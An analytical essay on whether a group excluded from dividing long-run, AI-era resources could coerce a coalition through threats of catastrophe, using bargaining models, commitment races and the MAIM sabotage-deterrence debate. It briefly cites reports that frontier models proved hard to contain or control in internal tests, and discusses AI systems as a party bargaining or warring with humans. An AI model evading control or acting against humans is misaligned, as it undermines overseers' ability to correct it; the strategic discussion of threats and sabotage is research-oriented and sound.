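Defenders now have better tools than most groups could get. Axios reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Anthropic has also begun to use AI to remove whole classes of software flaws. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

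This advantage has limits. Many hospitals, water companies and small governments have neither the strongest models nor the staff to act on what such models find, and an attacker needs only one way in that the defender hasn't closed. The stronger models may also be unsafe to use widely. Axios reports that they have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. The advantage would disappear if the group worked inside a leading AI company or had stolen its best model.

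Better AI helps less against a biological attack than against an attack on software. It could speed up the search for a treatment, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while the disease spread. A biological threat would therefore remain more effective against a technically superior opponent. The attack would also be harder to limit, since the disease could reach the group's own members and supporters, and nobody could call it off once a government had agreed to the demand.

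## Whether an excluded group could demand a share of the future

Suppose a coalition of governments and companies controls the most capable AI systems and is about to divide up the resources people could use over the very long run, most of which lie beyond Earth. The coalition plans to give one group none of these resources. The group can cause a catastrophe, but it cannot take or hold anything the coalition wants to keep. Nobody has ever been in this position, so any answer to whether the group could demand a share has to extend the evidence about nuclear-armed states, armed groups and hackers, with help from theoretical work on bargaining over the future.

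### Who owns what nobody has reached

Whether the group's demand is deterrent or compellent depends on who owns the resources, and the law does not settle that. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space and calls its exploration and use "the province of all mankind". Yet since 2015 American law has let American companies own what they extract there. The group could argue that the coalition is seizing common property, and the coalition could answer that the resources will belong to whoever can reach them, which only the coalition can do.

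| | If the resources belong to nobody | If they belong to the coalition by default |
|---|---|---|
| What the group is demanding | "Do not take all of it" | "Give us some of yours" |
| Kind of threat | Deterrent | Compellent |
| How the group sees exclusion | As a loss | As a missed gain |
| How the coalition sees sharing | As a smaller gain | As a loss |
| Who should fight harder, given loss aversion | The group | The coalition |

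Sechser's rule classifies a demand by the physical situation when it is made. Under this rule, a demand that the coalition leave a distant galaxy alone would be deterrent until someone had reached it, because the coalition could comply by doing nothing. The same demand would be compellent once the coalition had settled there. But an empty galaxy is worthless to a group that cannot travel to it. The group would also need ships, or a promise that the coalition would keep others out, and the coalition would have to act to provide either. A demand for a *usable* share is therefore partly compellent from the start, although this inference applies Sechser's rule far beyond the cases he wrote it for.

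The two sides may not accept the same baseline. If the coalition's members have already divided everything among themselves on paper, each would have to give up something it expects to own to meet the group's demand. The group, meanwhile, may believe the coalition has robbed it. Both would then see backing down as a loss, as rival claimants to land do. The group should meet less resistance if it makes its claim before anyone has drawn up an allocation.

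Resentment could also make the group more willing to act. Clifton's (2020) research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Clifton points out that rejecting an offer is equivalent to carrying out a costly threat. A purely self-interested player would accept any offer above zero, but people typically reject unfair ones, and a group offered nothing might feel the same way. However, a player who rejects a bad offer loses only a little money, whereas a group that caused a catastrophe could lose everything.

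The choice of baseline affects how strongly each side feels, but not what the group would lose by carrying out its threat.

### What the group would lose by acting

In the bargaining model used earlier, a group gains by fighting only if

*p* − *a* > *q*,

where *q* is its share in peace, *p* is its chance of winning everything and *a* is what fighting costs it. A group that can destroy but not conquer has a *p* close to zero, so the condition becomes −*a* > *q*. The left side is negative, and no share can be smaller than nothing. Carrying out the threat therefore leaves the group worse off whether it holds a tenth of the resources or none.

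The model counts only the disputed resources, but members of the group could also lose their lives, homes and freedom. The following example includes these losses, using invented figures, and is an inference from the model, which Fearon and Powell designed for states. Suppose the members value their lives and freedom at 100 units and a modest holding of long-run resources at 20. If they caused a catastrophe, the coalition would hunt them down and they could expect to keep only 5 units. Winning control of the long-run resources would bring them another 1,000.

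| The group's situation | What it has if it does nothing | What it has after carrying out the threat | What it loses by acting | Chance of winning needed to justify acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in peace with a modest holding | 120 | 5 | 115 | 11.5% |
| Left alive with no share | 100 | 5 | 95 | 9.5% |
| Under active suppression | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |

A group left in peace with a modest holding has the most to lose, so it has little reason to carry out a threat made to get more. The coalition has little reason to attack it either, since the holding is tiny and an attack might set off the catastrophe.

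Suppression is the strongest case for resistance. If the coalition is killing, imprisoning or scattering the group's members, they will lose almost everything whatever they do. Carrying out the threat still gains them nothing, but they lose only 5 more units by doing it, so revenge worth 10 units to them would be enough to make them act. The coalition has good reason to take that possibility seriously, and it can easily avoid the danger by not starting the suppression. Once the raids are under way, the threat has to make the coalition stop, which is harder. The coalition may think it has nearly succeeded, and it may not believe that a group it has just tried to destroy would hold back if spared.

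It is doubtful that a group left alive with no share could make a credible threat. Nobody is attacking its members, and they would have to give up 95 units to punish an exclusion that mainly affects people who are not yet born. Revenge worth 10 units would not make up for that loss. Their threat would be easier to believe if exclusion were a slow form of suppression, for example if the group depended on the coalition for energy and food and expected it to cut off both once it no longer needed the group's cooperation.

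Some people might also care much more about the distant future than about their own lives. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, discusses moral views on which value keeps rising in proportion to resources. On such a view, a comfortable life on Earth is worth almost nothing compared with what people could do with other galaxies. A group that held this view might regard exclusion as nearly a total loss, but causing a catastrophe would not give it any galaxies. The threat would make sense only if the group preferred that nobody have them, and the coalition could then hardly trust it to stop after receiving a share.

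### Why a tiny share might be worth paying

The best argument that the group could win something is that there is so much to divide. By common estimates, spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light could reach billions of galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society in which most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, while a few want to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other accessible galaxies, and both would think the future was about as good as it could be. They also argue that some views could be satisfied with a tiny share of the resources within reach.

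MacAskill and Moorhouse write about voluntary trade and treat threats as a danger to it. But the coalition would give up little by granting a small share, and that could also help a group that makes threats. Suppose the group wants one millionth of the resources, which is what about 8,000 people would get if everyone alive today received an equal share. Suppose also that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the value of the coalition's future. If refusing raised the chance of a catastrophe by just 1 in 10,000, the coalition's expected loss would be one hundred-thousandth of that value, or ten times what it would lose by granting the share.

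It can therefore make sense to give in to a threat that is hard to believe. In principle, this was also true when countries faced nuclear threats over provinces, and they refused the demands anyway. But giving up a province can weaken a country, whereas a coalition that gave up one galaxy in a million would lose nothing it needed to defend itself.

The argument depends on what the payment achieves. The table uses the same invented figures and gives each cost in millionths of the value of the coalition's future.

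| What the coalition does | What happens next | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses and leaves the group alone | A 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe | 10 |
| Pays | The danger ends | 1 |
| Pays | The group returns for 19 more shares | 20 |
| Pays | The group keeps its capability, and the danger falls by only 5 percent | 10.5 |
| Pays | Twenty imitators appear, each as dangerous as the first group | 201 |
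| Raids the group | A 1 in 1,000 chance that the raid sets off the catastrophe | 100 |
| Raids the group | A 1 in 1,000,000 chance that it does | 0.1 |

An excluded group would be likely to make repeated demands because its wants can grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people who bargained now might be content with things they soon have enough of, such as personal comforts. Once very rich, they would want more resources for purposes that have no natural limit and would be harder to satisfy. A final settlement would require the group to give up its capability, and it could not prove it had done so if the capability consisted of files or knowledge.

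Imitators are a bigger problem. Giving shares to 20 more groups would use up only 20 more millionths, but each group that acquired a catastrophic capability would add its own risk of disaster. A coalition that rewarded the first group for being dangerous would encourage others to become dangerous too.

The coalition could avoid this by giving everyone a minimum share under a general rule, whether or not they could do harm. Nobody would then gain by acquiring a weapon. The excluded group would get its millionth, as would any 8,000 harmless people. This is probably the most realistic way for such a group to get a share, although its threat would contribute little. At most, the existence of dangerous groups might help persuade the coalition to adopt the rule.

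Even then, the coalition might restrict how the group used its share. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that under majority rule, most people could ban activities that they do not value but a minority values highly. A group that wanted a galaxy in order to live by its own laws would gain little if the coalition's laws applied there.

### Disarming the group first

The coalition's choice depends heavily on how reliable a raid would be, as the table's last two rows show. If one raid in a thousand set off a catastrophe, the expected loss from raiding the group would be a hundred times the loss from giving in to its demand once. If only one in a million did, raiding would have a lower expected loss than any other option, and it would also discourage imitators. These figures leave out the wrong a raid would do to people who might never have carried out their threat, a concern that could restrain some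 coalitions but not others.

A group that makes a demand reveals that it exists and roughly what it can do, which may lead the coalition to try to destroy it. The group would then have less to lose, so its threat would be more believable, but its members would be much worse off than if they had kept quiet.

The coalition can disarm the group more gently by reducing its targets' vulnerability. Fixing software, stockpiling medicines and building backup systems harm none of the group's members, so they give it no new reason for revenge. These measures also protect against any other group that might try the same attack. However, the group may act before they are finished.

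MacAskill and Moorhouse give the coalition a further reason to spend heavily on preventing threats. On many moral views, bad outcomes weigh more than good ones, so using even a small fraction of resources to carry out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. But they doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone.

### Refusing every threat

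A coalition that expects to face many groups could adopt a policy of never giving in. A simple game in Clifton's agenda shows how this might work. In each cell below, the first number is the coalition's payoff and the second is the group's. The group commits to its threat, so it carries out the threat if the coalition refuses.

| | The group threatens | The group does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
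| **The coalition is committed to giving in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **The coalition is committed to refusing** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the group has already committed itself to carrying out its threat, the coalition does better to give in and lose 5 than to refuse and lose 10. If the coalition has visibly committed itself to refusing, the group does better to make no threat.

Each side therefore wants to bind itself before the other does. Clifton calls this a commitment race and compares it to two drivers speeding towards each other, each of whom has a reason to throw out the steering wheel first. If both bind themselves before noticing what the other has done, they end up in the lower left cell, the worst outcome for both. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post about threats from superintelligent AI, argues that threats are useless against anyone who has irrevocably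 committed to resisting them, but accepts that this does not solve the race to commit.

AI might make such commitments easier to prove. Clifton suggests that advanced AI systems could be partly transparent to one another, so that one system could check what another would do. This could help the coalition see that the group is about to bind itself, and perhaps intervene. It could also give the group more reason to bind itself, because a commitment works as a threat only if others can see it.

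The coalition's policy of refusing threats would still be hard to keep. When threatened, it would have to choose between losing a millionth of its future and risking a tenth of it, and some members would want to make an exception. One member might also give in secretly, as several European governments have done by paying ransoms for hostages. Yet the coalition seems more likely than the group to win a commitment race. It will deal with many more groups, so it benefits from a reputation for refusing, while a group that can attack only once has no later threats that a reputation could make more believable. The coalition is also likely to have better AI to bind itself to its policy. This comparison is an inference, and the coalition's advantage would not protect it against a group that does not know about the policy or does not care.

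Clifton also considers less rigid policies. A party could commit to carrying out its threat only if the other side rejected a particular division. This would avoid disaster as long as both sides had similar ideas of a reasonable division, but they may not. An excluded group might think it deserves an equal share per person, while the coalition might think any share at all is generous.

Clifton also proposes a surrogate goal. The target adopts an extra goal that it does not really value, but acts as if it did when threatened. Carrying out a threat against this goal must hurt the threatening group slightly less than carrying out the original threat, so in Clifton's example the group would lose 1.9 instead of 2. A rational group would then threaten the surrogate goal, and if it carried out the threat, the target would lose nothing it really valued. The idea might suit an AI system whose goals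 others can inspect, but it is hard to see how a coalition of humans could convince anyone that it cared about a surrogate as much as about its own survival.

### Leverage that runs out

One catastrophe could affect almost everyone, because people live on one planet and depend on many of the same systems. That would change if people settled around many stars. An attack on one settlement would leave the others unharmed and give them years of warning. A group that stayed on Earth could threaten an ever smaller part of what the coalition valued.

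A model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows what this does to the temptation to strike first. An attacker has a chance *π* of disarming its opponent completely. If it fails, it suffers retaliation worth *D*, and it pays *I* in either case. It breaks even if disarming the opponent is worth

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. With a 50 percent chance of success, the attacker would need to gain at least 1,020 from disarming the group. It would need about 122 at 90 percent and about 20 at 99 percent. As the coalition's defences improve, *π* rises and *D* falls, so smaller gains would justify an attack. The group loses its ability to demand anything and also some of its ability to resist suppression.

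The same article assumes that once a leading state had AGI (AI with at least broadly human abilities) that did what the state wanted, no weaker party could retaliate and the leader would dominate everyone else completely. Patell and Guest (2026) are more cautious, stressing in *Demonstrating Restraint* that nobody knows whether AI could give a state such an advantage.

If leverage does run out, the group has to obtain a promise while the coalition still fears it, and the coalition has to keep that promise long after the fear has gone. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most bargaining to take place before space is widely settled, so people would be trading claims on resources that nobody had yet reached. They also point out that the result of a bargain depends on what happens if the parties do not agree. The group can make disagreement dangerous for the coalition now but may not be able to later,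 when the coalition could reopen the question.

Patell and Guest study a similar problem, in which the United States tries to convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles. A dominant state's incentives would change along with its power, so its present good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act later. Its leaders and their aims would also change.

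Most of the usual remedies work badly under these conditions:

| Way to make a promise believable | Why it may fail |
|---|---|
| Promise in public, so that breaking the promise damages the state's reputation | Voters may not mind, and a dominant state may no longer need other countries' goodwill |
| Pay a large cost now to show good faith | A state planning to break the promise would pay too, because it has more to gain by being trusted |
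| Place assets in escrow, to be forfeited if the state breaks its word | Rapid growth could make the assets trivial |
| Build AI systems that refuse to help break the promise | Outsiders could not easily rule out secret systems, and later systems might not refuse |

Patell and Guest think that several of these measures together might still be enough, because other countries would be unsure how much power the United States was going to gain. Those countries might also need reassurance only until they caught up. A small group that wants a share of the long-run future is in a considerably worse position, because it would probably never catch up and the promise would have to last indefinitely.

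MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligence could enable contracts that nobody can break. If so, the group could accept a share without worrying that the coalition's future leaders would renege. But Patell and Guest warn that a technique for permanently fixing the behaviour of AI systems could also lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. The coalition could use such a technique to make the group's exclusion permanent.

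The group could instead ask for something immediate, such as a working spacecraft. This would be harder to take back than a legal claim because the coalition might not be able to catch it after it left, though the coalition could still arrive later with greater force. Ukraine exchanged warheads for promises, and its experience gives the group good reason to prefer the spacecraft. But the group might need the coalition's help to build one, and the coalition could delay until it no longer had anything to fear.

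The excluded party might also be a population of AI systems. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war to humans and AI systems with broadly human capabilities. He argues that both sides would have particular trouble making commitments. They would also struggle to judge each other's strength, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems' inner workings hard to interpret. A coalition might refuse a settlement that required only small concessions if it underestimated the AI systems, or attack too soon if it overestimated them.

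### Sabotage as a way to prevent exclusion

States that fear exclusion could sabotage the project that would exclude them, rather than accept exclusion or threaten a catastrophe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence based on this option, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, then bomb data centres if those failed. States would hold back from trying because they would expect this response.

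The threat is much easier to believe than a threat of catastrophe because carrying it out would benefit the state that made it. A state that wrecked a rival's project would keep its own place in the world, at least for a time. In the model's terms, it would be defending its existing *q* without having to conquer anything. The harm is also limited and falls on the thing the saboteur fears.

As in the Cuban missile crisis, the parties disagree about the baseline. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replied that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one trying to change the balance of power.

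Rehman and colleagues also raised an objection that resembles the problem of assurance. A state that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses nearly as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, since it would push states towards less dangerous methods and force them to spend money on protection. That is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival down, but the threat still gives the rival little reason to stop.

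The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of advanced AI, gives the longest list of difficulties in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks has proposed treating fully automated AI research as the line that no state may cross. MIRI argues that a project could go from that point to a decisive advantage too quickly for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the interval at months to years. Even so, a foreign government would have to detect the change from outside, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the plan understates how hard this is.

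MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises where players represented the United States and China, the two sides often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued. A state that wanted a stronger deterrent would then have to threaten other targets as punishment, which carries a greater risk of escalation.

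The threat of sabotage also weakens over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of a missile attack would remain, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. American researchers are already proposing ways to punish sabotage or reduce its effects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if anyone attacks its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI resilient enough to discourage attacks. Either policy would leave an excluded state with less leverage.

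Sabotage can at best keep a rival from taking everything, but winning a share would require a further agreement. MIRI suggests future research on combining threats with inducements and believable assurances that states will share the benefits of AI. A state that could delay a rival's project for several years would have time to negotiate such an agreement and something to offer in return.

A small group is unlikely to have the intelligence services, cyber forces and missiles that the plan relies on. It might damage one data centre, but the owner could carry on elsewhere and the police would look for the group. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to cooperate in keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from rogue actors. If their plan worked, it would protect weaker states from exclusion but remove whatever leverage a small group had.
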